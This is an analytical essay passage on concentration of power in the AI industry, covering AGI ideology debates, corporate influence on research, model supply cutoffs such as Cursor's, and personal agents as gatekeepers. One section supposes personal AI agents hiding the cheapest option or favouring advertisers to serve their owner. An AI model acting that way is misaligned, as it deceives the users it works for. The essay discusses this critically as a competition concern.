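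AI has also improved greatly since March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel listed long-term planning among the fundamental weaknesses of the systems of the time. The best models then succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026 they had the same success rate on tasks of up to 27 hours, according to the evaluation group METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). In the same month, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

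These advances came from new training methods and tool use as well as larger models, so they don't prove that scale alone leads to AGI. They do make the respondents' confidence about the limits of current approaches look misplaced. The firms' leaders bet on scaling when most of these researchers doubted it, which matters more for the question of ideology. It suggests a real shared conviction, although this may partly be because researchers who believed in scaling had a good reason to join firms that could afford it.

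### From mission statements to central planning

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-developed argument that the firms' aims themselves concentrate power. The group included economists, a political philosopher and the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan. They criticised "actually existing AI", a term modelled on "actually existing socialism". They meant the vision that the largest firms were funding, not AI techniques in general, many of which they considered useful.

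They began with three short statements of purpose. One was OpenAI's mission, with its definition of AGI. Another was Hassabis's plan for DeepMind to "solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else". The last was the goal LeCun had set for Facebook AI Research, "human-level AI". From these they drew three commitments:

1. **Human competition.** The firms measure success against human abilities and want to surpass them.
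2. **Autonomy.** The machine should work without human input or oversight, and the less it needs people, the more intelligent it seems.
3. **Centralisation.** A small group of engineers comes to direct a great deal of capital and make decisions for everyone else.

Siddarth and colleagues present centralisation as a consequence of trying to build AI that competes with humans and acts autonomously, so the firms need not have wanted centralisation for its own sake. If people judge a system by the intelligence it shows on its own, its builders have reason to put as many resources as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible. Their main example is Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which then had about 150 employees. They calculate that the capital per employee was similar to that of Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975.

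Siddarth and colleagues add that the firms' hopes and fears both favour control by a few. The firms hope that a small, well-funded group will achieve something that benefits everyone, and they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe unless someone controls it tightly. The researchers compare such control to central planning, which failed because planners couldn't know enough about local conditions. They also rewrite OpenAI's mission, replacing AGI with "universal central planning".

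The first commitment is easy to confirm, since nearly every definition of AGI uses people as the standard. The second fits OpenAI's charter well but the other two firms less well. Siddarth and colleagues concede that LeCun's brief statement hardly shows it. They also concede that DeepMind often avoided a narrow focus on matching people, and they praise AlphaFold as a system that complements human scientists.

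The argument's weakest step is from autonomy to centralisation. How much a machine relies on people when it works is separate from how many people own it or can change it. DeepSeek, for example, aims at AGI and lets anyone download its models. Developers also compete fiercely for researchers and pay them extraordinary sums, rather than keeping their research staff small to make their machines look more autonomous.

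Concentration also occurs without any wish to replace people. Siddarth and colleagues cite personal computers and the internet as products of a better tradition, which aimed to extend human abilities. Yet Microsoft came to dominate personal computer software, and Google internet search. Siddarth and colleagues also count Copilot, an assistant for programmers, as a partial alternative to the dominant vision, but it ran on an OpenAI model. The high fixed cost of training a leading model would favour a few large firms whether the model assisted workers or replaced them.

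Their point about fear is stronger, because the belief that AI is dangerous is a direct reason to favor central control. A developer that thinks its model could help someone make a biological weapon has a reason not to publish the parameters, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have cited such dangers. Keeping a model closed also protects the firm's revenue, so it is hard to tell how much fear contributes to the decision.

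Siddarth and colleagues anticipated the objection that the profit motive was to blame. They replied that social media companies had maximised clicks and other crude measures that were poor guides even to long-term profit, which suggested that a way of thinking had also shaped their choices. This may be right about social media, but it does less to explain why AI companies became large.

### The TESCREAL bundle

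Many founders of these firms knew one another and shared investors. Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind in 2012, co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later founded xAI. According to Merchant, OpenAI's first backers also included Altman, the investor Peter Thiel, LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business. Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and announced Anthropic five months later with $124 million in funding. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has long worried about human extinction, led that round and had also invested in DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, later joined Microsoft to lead its AI work.

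The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that these people also inherited a common set of ideas. In a 2024 paper they called it the TESCREAL bundle, after seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism, which wants to improve human bodies and minds with technology.
- Extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds.
- Singularitarianism, which expects machines to surpass human intelligence fairly soon.
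- Rationalism, a community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason.
- Effective altruism, which uses evidence to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres read leading figures' writings, used investigative journalism to trace funding, and drew on histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) lists four features that Gebru and Torres say the movements share. The movements descend from transhumanism, which eugenicists first developed, and many people belong to several of them. They expect either a utopia or an apocalypse. They share discriminatory attitudes, including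 a fixation on IQ. They have rich supporters, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen.

Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views, but maintain that the views drive the AGI race. In a later encyclopaedia entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres states more directly that the race "emerged out of" the movement. In *Whose Safety?*, Ahmed et al. (2026) apply the argument to AI safety. They write that the movement's concern with catastrophe has shaped developers' published safety frameworks, and that its promise to liberate humanity leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

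Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are condemning the sick and hungry to death. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. To a medieval peasant, the two parties would seem to agree on almost everything, such as voting and free speech. The TESCREAL label can help an outsider see such shared assumptions.

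Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some premises as if they held one ideology. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also thinks the dispute is mostly about facts. Anyone who believes that AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it, even without a philosophy about the distant future. Some left-wing futurists also reject the label, which they compare to a conspiracy theory. They would rather correct the flaws in futurist philosophies than abandon them.

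If the same bundle of ideologies leads Yudkowsky to demand a halt and Andreessen to demand full speed, it can't by itself explain why firms build AGI. This is a serious difficulty for Gebru and Torres. The bundle could still explain why so many talented and wealthy people came to think that AI mattered more than anything else. The link to eugenics adds little to this explanation, because an idea's origins don't show what an engineer believes today, and an engineer could want AGI without ever having heard of transhumanism.

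Other critics describe a broader outlook. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) attributes to AI executives the belief that technological change is inherently good and solves problems better than anything else. This description probably fits more executives than TESCREAL does. But it would also fit much of the technology industry before anyone there talked about AGI, so it can't explain what distinguishes these firms.

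*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds that an essay by Altman and another by Amodei both present AGI as the next stage of human history. Altman places an "Intelligence Age" at the end of a sequence of earlier ages, and Amodei writes that AI will speed humanity towards where it was already going. Neither treats AGI as the result of recent investment decisions, which people could have made differently.

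The belief that AI is inevitable may affect competition more than any other belief these leaders share, because it makes holding back seem pointless. In a May 2015 email that Merchant quotes, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since somebody was going to build it, he thought it would be better if Google didn't build it first.

### AGI as a way to raise money

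Firms may use similar language because they want money from the same investors, even if their beliefs differ. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI sustains spending on data centres and chips, and that warnings of catastrophe help too, because they make the technology seem powerful. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that firms and investors present building AGI as an ethical duty. Its most extreme example is Andreessen's claim that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

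Merchant compares OpenAI's use of the term "AGI" with its search for funds. When OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, it wrote of "human-level AI". "AGI" became central in its charter of April 2018. By then OpenAI needed much more money, and it had announced Musk's departure two months earlier. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm. That spring, Altman told an audience that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money. It had told investors that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. In July, OpenAI announced $1 billion from Microsoft under a headline about "beneficial AGI".

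The timing is only suggestive, because OpenAI has raised money so often that almost any statement about AGI would fall near a funding round. One of the largest deals, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, also doesn't fit the pattern, since by Merchant's own account the announcement didn't mention AGI. ChatGPT was already a huge success by then, so OpenAI may have had less need to pitch investors on AGI.

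There is also evidence that Altman believed what he was saying. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Merchant thinks that Musk and Altman were also trying to weaken Google, but grants that many of those involved believe in the risks, and says that their belief makes no difference to how the risks are used in marketing. Sincerity does matter for predicting what a firm will do. A firm that talks about AGI only to attract investors would stop once another story raised more money, while a firm that believes in AGI might pursue it at a loss.

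### Moral and political differences

A better test of shared values is what the firms do when acting on those values hurts them. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

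OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. Altman said the agreement respected similar limits. The two companies may therefore disagree less about what is right than about how much business to risk for it.

They have also taken opposite sides in elections. In August 2025, Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Senior people at two firms with almost the same goal thus funded opposing campaigns about how governments should treat it.

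Microsoft's stated position on autonomy differs from OpenAI's charter. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. It is too early to say whether the code will make Microsoft's models differ much from OpenAI's.

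In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg contrasted Meta's aim of giving each person a superintelligent assistant with the plans of others in the industry, who he said wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave people to live on handouts. Siddarth and colleagues had made a similar charge against the industry four years earlier, and they included Zuckerberg's company in it.

Firms have changed their positions on openness as their circumstances changed, so their disagreement over it may not be one of principle. Altman promised in 2015 that OpenAI's work would be "open source and usable by everyone". The company later kept its best models closed without giving up its mission. Meta promoted open weights while it was trying to catch up, but in 2025 Zuckerberg said the company would have to be careful about what it released. A firm that is behind gains users and goodwill by giving a model away,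 while the leader would be giving away its main product.

Few founders of Chinese AI developers came from the circles that Gebru and Torres describe. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was Alibaba's goal too. DeepSeek promises to approach the problem with "long-termism", but in Chinese business the word usually means patience with investments rather than a philosophy about future generations. China's government has put more emphasis on spreading AI through industry than on AGI. These companies adopted the same goal and method as the American firms, but show little sign of sharing the Californian movements' beliefs. They could have borrowed both from the American firms, so their example is stronger evidence against the claim that those movements keep the race going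 than against the claim that the movements helped to start it.

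## Do the leading firms shape what AI researchers study?

The leading AI firms largely decide who can study the most capable models, and how closely. It is less clear that they have changed what other researchers work on, because university researchers had their own reasons to adopt the methods that firms favour.

The leading firms can influence research because they own most of the compute, hire experienced researchers, pay for some university projects and sponsor conferences. Other researchers try to beat the scores of the firms' models. The firms also decide who may examine those models and how much to publish about them.

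### Compute, people and the largest models

The best-known measurements of industry's role in AI research come from a 2023 *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. According to MIT Sloan, Thompson said rising costs were pricing academics out of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The group's follow-up, *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, published by Brookings, gives these figures.

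| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The biggest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Best results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

Academics kept publishing papers but mostly stopped building the biggest models, so industry's share of those models rose much more than its share of papers. By 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Demand for AI chips on Canada's public research computers had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years only a fifth of that demand could be met. Companies also hired AI professors away from American universities at eight times the 2006 rate.

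Companies have since come to build almost all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities together made five, and a university working alone made one. The list is hand-picked, partly for state-of-the-art results, which favours developers with the most compute. The counts also change. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a later version of the chapter containing these figures, raised the American count from 50 models to 59.

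Academia still produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5% from industry, but most academics have very little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A public American programme supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In 2023 a task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full version, a small fraction of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026.

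Researchers outside the leading firms can still study some important questions on small budgets. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers did this by selecting and cleaning their training data.

### Grants, conferences and benchmarks

Company grants seem to fund a small share of AI research. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the acknowledgements of almost 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of the papers credited a company with funding, 51% credited only governments or nonprofits, and the rest named no funder. The true share funded by companies is probably higher, since authors sometimes forget to name a sponsor and may not count free access to chips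 or models as funding.

Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no stated funder. But funding type is only weakly correlated with citations (0.133). Gnewuch and Ruas say it therefore accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%.

They also describe company-funded research as insular, because it cites other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average. Papers with other kinds of funding, or none, show an even stronger tendency to cite their own group. Company-funded papers make 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones. These gaps are too small to suggest that companies fund a separate kind of science.

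Researchers who accept corporate grants don't necessarily agree with their funders. Thompson's group at MIT, which discloses grants from Microsoft and IBM, has warned about industry's influence.

Conferences also depend on company sponsorship, which Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* treats as another way for firms to gain influence. The standards for accepting papers may matter more. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging machine-learning papers by their ideas, objects that reviewers often expect large-scale experiments by default. A researcher with four chips may be unable to test a good idea at the scale reviewers want. Many reviewers work at universities, so academics help enforce a standard that suits the firms.

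### How varied is AI research?

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) is the most direct attempt to measure whether the field was becoming narrower. The researchers collected 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where scientists share work before formal publication, and picked out those on AI. An algorithm then formed topics from words that tend to appear in the same abstracts, such as "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare". The researchers removed generic topics, which left about 560.

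They then measured diversity in three ways. "Balance" shows how evenly papers are spread over topics, and one version applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to topics instead of firms. The Weitzman measure shows how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the field by the distance between them, then adds up the results.

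Suppose a field has only two topics, each with half the papers. If the topics are photographs and video, which are 0.2 apart, the Rao-Stirling score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If they are photographs and formal logic, which are 0.8 apart, the score is 0.20. If photographs then grow to 90% of the papers, the score drops to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072, even though the field still covers both topics.

Two measures of diversity, balance and Rao-Stirling, rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising from 2017. A third, the Weitzman measure, levelled off earlier in most versions. Klinger and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they used another algorithm or a different definition of AI papers. The field had therefore stopped becoming more varied, but this is a weaker finding than the narrowing in the paper's title. The data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

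Papers with a company author were less varied than the rest on all three measures, in repeated random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. They concentrated on language, computer vision, online advertising, recommendations and making chips run faster. Papers without a company author more often dealt with medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

The difference is less certain for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how much each published, and found a statistically clear difference between companies and other organisations in only five of 18 versions of the test. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had some of the narrowest research programmes, as did Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. These universities also worked with companies more than most.

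*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that universities and companies wrote AI papers together less often than expected between 2021 and early 2025, which suggests that they have grown more separate. The paper does not show whether they now study different things.

### The values in influential papers

Researchers can work on many topics and still judge all of them by the same standards. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined those standards in 100 of the most-cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read more than 3,500 sentences and noted each quality that the papers presented as desirable.

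Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of papers, followed by generalisation (working on new data) in 89%. Efficiency appeared in 84%, but usually as a way to train bigger models, and only 15% of those papers valued using few resources. About 15% of all papers explained how the project met a social need, and 1% discussed possible harm.

Over the same decade, the share of these papers with company authors or funding rose from 45% to 79%, and the share with authors from the largest technology companies rose from 13% to 47%. Birhane and colleagues argue that the values they found help centralise power and are consistent with the growing corporate presence.

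That may be true, but they didn't test whether the values changed between the two periods. If authors in 2008 already cared mainly about performance, as seems likely, companies joined a culture that academics had created. The sample also consists of papers that other researchers chose to cite, so it describes what the field rewards rather than what most researchers do. Judging values takes interpretation, and the readers agreed only moderately on which values each paper contained.

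Companies seem to have less influence through published papers than they had a few years ago, although their influence through models has grown. Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The six apparently exclude joint papers with universities, because Google alone contributed to seven of that year's 100.

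### Did the firms cause the change?

The timing gives little support to the idea that companies narrowed the field simply by joining it. In Klinger and colleagues' data, the share of AI papers involving the 15 most active companies grew to about 25% in the second half of the 2010s. Research diversity also grew for much of that time. When diversity stalled, the companies' share was flat and later fell.

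Companies of all kinds made up only about a tenth of the institutions listed on AI papers, so their own choice of topics could have only a limited effect on the field. Any large effect would have to come from changing what other researchers studied.

There is some evidence that the leading firms shape what AI researchers study. Klinger and colleagues found that papers involving companies received about twice as many citations as others, even after adjusting for topic, year and number of institutions. But researchers can cite a company's paper because they used a free tool, not because they followed the company's research agenda. For example, Meta's PyTorch, which much of the field uses to build neural networks, has brought its creators a great many citations.

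Academics also had good reason to adopt deep learning without pressure from companies. In 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto convinced many of them by winning an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It ran on graphics chips developed for video games. The method then kept working on speech, translation and much else, so a student who ignored it would have been taking a risk.

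Klinger and colleagues also cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers crowd into the leading technology even though society would benefit if some of them kept working on the alternatives. Companies play no special part in this result. Losing some variety may also do no harm, since researchers can stick with old methods out of habit or because they lack the equipment for new ones.

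Most plausibly, deep learning's success drew both groups to it, and companies then made it easier to stay by giving away software and trained models that suited the method and offering high salaries to people who had mastered it. Klinger and colleagues say their analysis is descriptive and cannot establish cause. A better test would be to follow individual researchers before and after they joined a company or began working with one. Another would be to compare academics who won public compute with similar applicants who just missed out. If the winners moved towards larger models, a shortage of chips had been holding them back. If they chose neglected topics instead, dependence on companies might have been steering them.

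### Should AGI be the field's goal?

Firms may also influence research by defining what counts as progress. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), sixteen researchers argue that AGI is a bad goal for the field because pursuing it worsens six existing problems, which they call traps.

Three of the traps come from vagueness. People who want different things use the same word, which creates an "illusion of consensus". Vagueness also leads to bad science, because nobody can test a claim of progress towards something undefined. The third trap is "generality debt", in which developers promise that a system will do everything and so put off deciding what it should do well.

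The other traps concern who chooses the goal and why. People present AGI as a purely technical aim, although any definition favours some abilities over others. Researchers can also adopt a goal because of money or luck rather than merit, as in a "lottery", such as when they chase top benchmark scores that are a poor guide to real use. And the pursuit of AGI excludes people, including experts in the fields that AI is supposed to master and researchers who can't afford the compute.

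Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals at once and that a larger group of people choose those goals. They also answer the main objection, that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. One such attempt, a scale of AGI levels by Google DeepMind researchers, avoids some of the confusion by separating what a system can do from predictions about its risks.

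They concede that better definitions might solve some of the problems, but argue that a single goal would still crowd out others, and that "intelligence" and "generality" attract hype however carefully anyone defines them. They also fear that people's needs get lost in the pursuit of a technology. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

That alternative is at least as vague as AGI, so it would fail their own demand for specific goals. Their case for having many goals is stronger, and the history of deep learning supports it, since most of the field neglected neural networks for decades before they succeeded. Defenders of AGI can answer that general methods have repeatedly outperformed specialised ones, but this supports using general methods, not pursuing a single goal.

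The dispute may affect budgets more than researchers' beliefs. Most respondents to the AAAI survey already ranked an acceptable balance of risks and benefits above the direct pursuit of AGI, but the firms that control most of the compute have mostly chosen to pursue AGI.

### What firms no longer publish

Much of today's AI builds on research that companies shared freely. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, which threatened Google's business. Firms have since had a reason to be more careful about what they publish.

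OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open for four. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University.

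Firms also seem to need conferences less. The share of conference papers with company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were turning to their own websites and preprints instead. Outside experts don't review work released this way before publication, and its authors can leave out whatever they like.

A company can also object to what its own staff write. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethics team, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and Google opposed its publication. Klinger and colleagues write that the dispute ended with both being dismissed. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that it had dismissed Mitchell for breaking company rules. The case shows that a firm may resist criticism of its main technology, but not how often this happens. The 2025 paper against AGI had sixteen authors,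 two of whom worked at Google when it came out.

### Safety research and its subjects

Secrecy matters most for safety research, because developers control much of the evidence about their own products. How much an outsider can learn depends on the kind of access:

- With access only to a model's answers, a researcher can test whether it gives dangerous or biased advice.
- With the parameters, a researcher can also examine what happens inside the model and try removing its safeguards.
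- With the training data and earlier versions, a researcher can investigate how a harmful tendency arose.

The first kind of access can be enough for important work. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-recognition systems had racial and gender biases. But developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 only as an online service that other programs can call, so outsiders could send these models questions but not look inside them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that academics may be formally free to study frontier systems but lack the means to check claims about them.

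Open-weight models reduce this dependence. The best of them are a few months behind the closed frontier on general tests, so outsiders can study fairly recent systems without asking permission. The largest ones, though, need far more than four chips. A finding about an open model also may not hold for a closed one with different training and safeguards, and outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally unless the company agrees.

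Safety researchers employed by the developers have better access, but their employers can decide what they publish. Independent researchers may also have financial ties. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study of papers in leading journals on AI's ethical and social effects, which found that 59% had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Such ties don't make a finding wrong, but readers need to know about them. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that only a handful of machine-learning papers included a conflict-of-interest statement.

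## Do the leading firms shape which AI products exist?

The leading firms largely set the terms on which other companies can build AI products, but they have less control over what those companies invent. Many applications run on a few models, and a model's owner can raise its price, change how it behaves or stop supplying it. Even products that run on different models often give similar answers and make the same mistakes.

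### What the owner of a model controls

A company might sell lawyers a program that drafts contracts without having a copy of the model that writes them. When a lawyer asks for a clause, the program adds its own instructions and some relevant documents, then sends everything to the model owner's computers. The model writes the clause, and the program displays it. The company pays the model's owner for every token sent and received.

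*AI Neutrality* (2026), a report published by Vanderbilt University, describes such models as platforms for other firms' applications. It argues that the models' owners have a conflict of interest because they also sell applications.

Suppose a company sells lawyers a contract program for $20 a month, and a typical lawyer uses 10 million tokens a month. If the company pays the model's owner $1 per million tokens, it spends $10 on the model and has $10 left for everything else. If the price rises to $1.50, it has only $5 left. Suppose the owner then launches its own contract program, and serving a million tokens costs it $0.30. It can charge lawyers $12 and have $9 left, while the original company would have only $2 left at that price even without the increase. But if another developer sells an equally good model for $1 per million tokens, the company can switch, and the owner loses a customer.

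Owners also decide what customers may do with a model. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, forbid customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models. Owners also set a model's default behaviour through training, such as which medical questions it refuses, and a new version can change how a customer's finished product behaves.

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on the kind of access it offers. In examples from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people could use Midjourney v7 only through its own application, so nobody else could build on it. Other firms' programs could send requests to Claude 4, and customers could train GPT-5 further for their own needs. Developers can withdraw models offered in these ways, but they cannot withdraw a model that customers can download, such as Llama 4.

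### Cursor and its suppliers

Cursor is a popular tool for writing software with AI. It grew by offering models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell competing tools, Codex and Claude Code. In 2026 SpaceX, the owner of xAI, acquired Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*.

On August 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed November 12 as the last day. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, it said it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It said Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. OpenAI also said the 11 weeks' notice was the longest the contract provided for.

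The Information describes the decision as an escalation of the feud between Altman and Musk. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because Cursor now belonged to a direct competitor. The public record doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

Cursor was better prepared than most application firms would be. It already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Developers could also connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor. But Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, warned that several of the most convenient features work only with models that Cursor supplies.

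Windsurf, another coding tool, said that Anthropic had sharply cut its access to two Claude models in June 2025, while OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. This is according to a TechCrunch story that the Chinese portal 新浪网 (Sina) summarised in *AI编程商战启动* (2026).

In both cases, a developer cut off a customer that a competitor had bought or seemed about to buy. This is good evidence that developers withhold supply to hurt competitors, but not that they choose which independent applications succeed. The threat still matters to independent firms, because one that sells itself to a model developer has to expect the other developers to stop supplying it.

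### Personal agents as gatekeepers

Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents that can shop, make bookings and handle messages for their users. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) sets out the case against these agents made by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

Colville argues that these companies want a single assistant to replace dozens of apps and websites. If most people bought groceries, booked holidays and read the news through the same agent, its owner could charge sellers high commissions, favour advertisers and use what it knew about each customer to set personal prices. It would also influence which political news people saw, and could threaten to cut off services they depended on.

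Colville expects companies that already own widely used products to have an advantage. By the article's count, Google can connect its assistant to 29 of its own products, including Gmail, Maps and Android, and Microsoft can do the same with 18.

Some platforms have tried to keep other companies' agents out. Amazon sued the start-up Perplexity over Comet, a browser that can shop for its user, arguing that it put customers' data at risk. The Open Markets Institute fears that the agents that succeed will be those with good connections to large platforms rather than the best products. Meta blocked rival assistants from WhatsApp, and Italian and EU authorities responded with interim measures, according to Claw Times. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* explains that European rules also require the owners of dominant operating systems to give rival agents the same access to a device's features as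 their own.

But agents might weaken today's gatekeepers. KGI's *Agentic Information Future*, a research project at Georgetown University, says agents could seriously disrupt or even replace search engines and social media as the main sources of information. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* likewise expects AI applications to change competition in digital markets, and warns that rules written for the old platforms could soon be out of date.

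Platforms get much of their power from habit and from the effort of comparing alternatives. An agent can take over that effort, for example by comparing 50 insurance policies for a user. With six large companies competing, a company whose agent hid the cheapest policy would risk losing users to a rival. The rival's agent could make switching easier by copying users' preferences and setting up their accounts.

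Colville accepts that the risks are lower when people can easily change agents, so the disagreement is largely about how easy that will be. An agent that has learned a family's habits over two years and can log in to all its accounts will be harder to replace than a chatbot, which takes a minute to change. Competition also works only if customers notice bad treatment, and a person who never sees the cheaper policy has no reason to leave. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* therefore argues that agents should either serve their users or make clear when they are serving a company. Many new agents are now on sale, so a monopoly is still only a prediction.

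### Replacing workers or assisting them

Some economists think that AI companies build the wrong kind of product. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that the field's old ambition of imitating people leads to machines that replace them, whereas human work becomes more valuable when machines do things people can't. He imagines robots taking over every job in ancient Greece, which would have given people plenty of leisure but no modern medicine. Replacement can raise output too, but it shifts bargaining power from workers to the machines' owners. The trap is that workers then have too little power to change course.

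In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made the related claim that firms automate work even where the gain is small. They called the results "so-so" technologies. A self-checkout machine, for example, replaces a cashier but leaves the customer to do the scanning.

One reason they give is that the United States taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software. Suppose a worker takes home $40,000 and taxes bring the employer's cost to $50,000. Software that does the job equally well for $45,000 saves the employer $5,000. Without the taxes, the worker would be cheaper than the software, and the employer would keep the worker.

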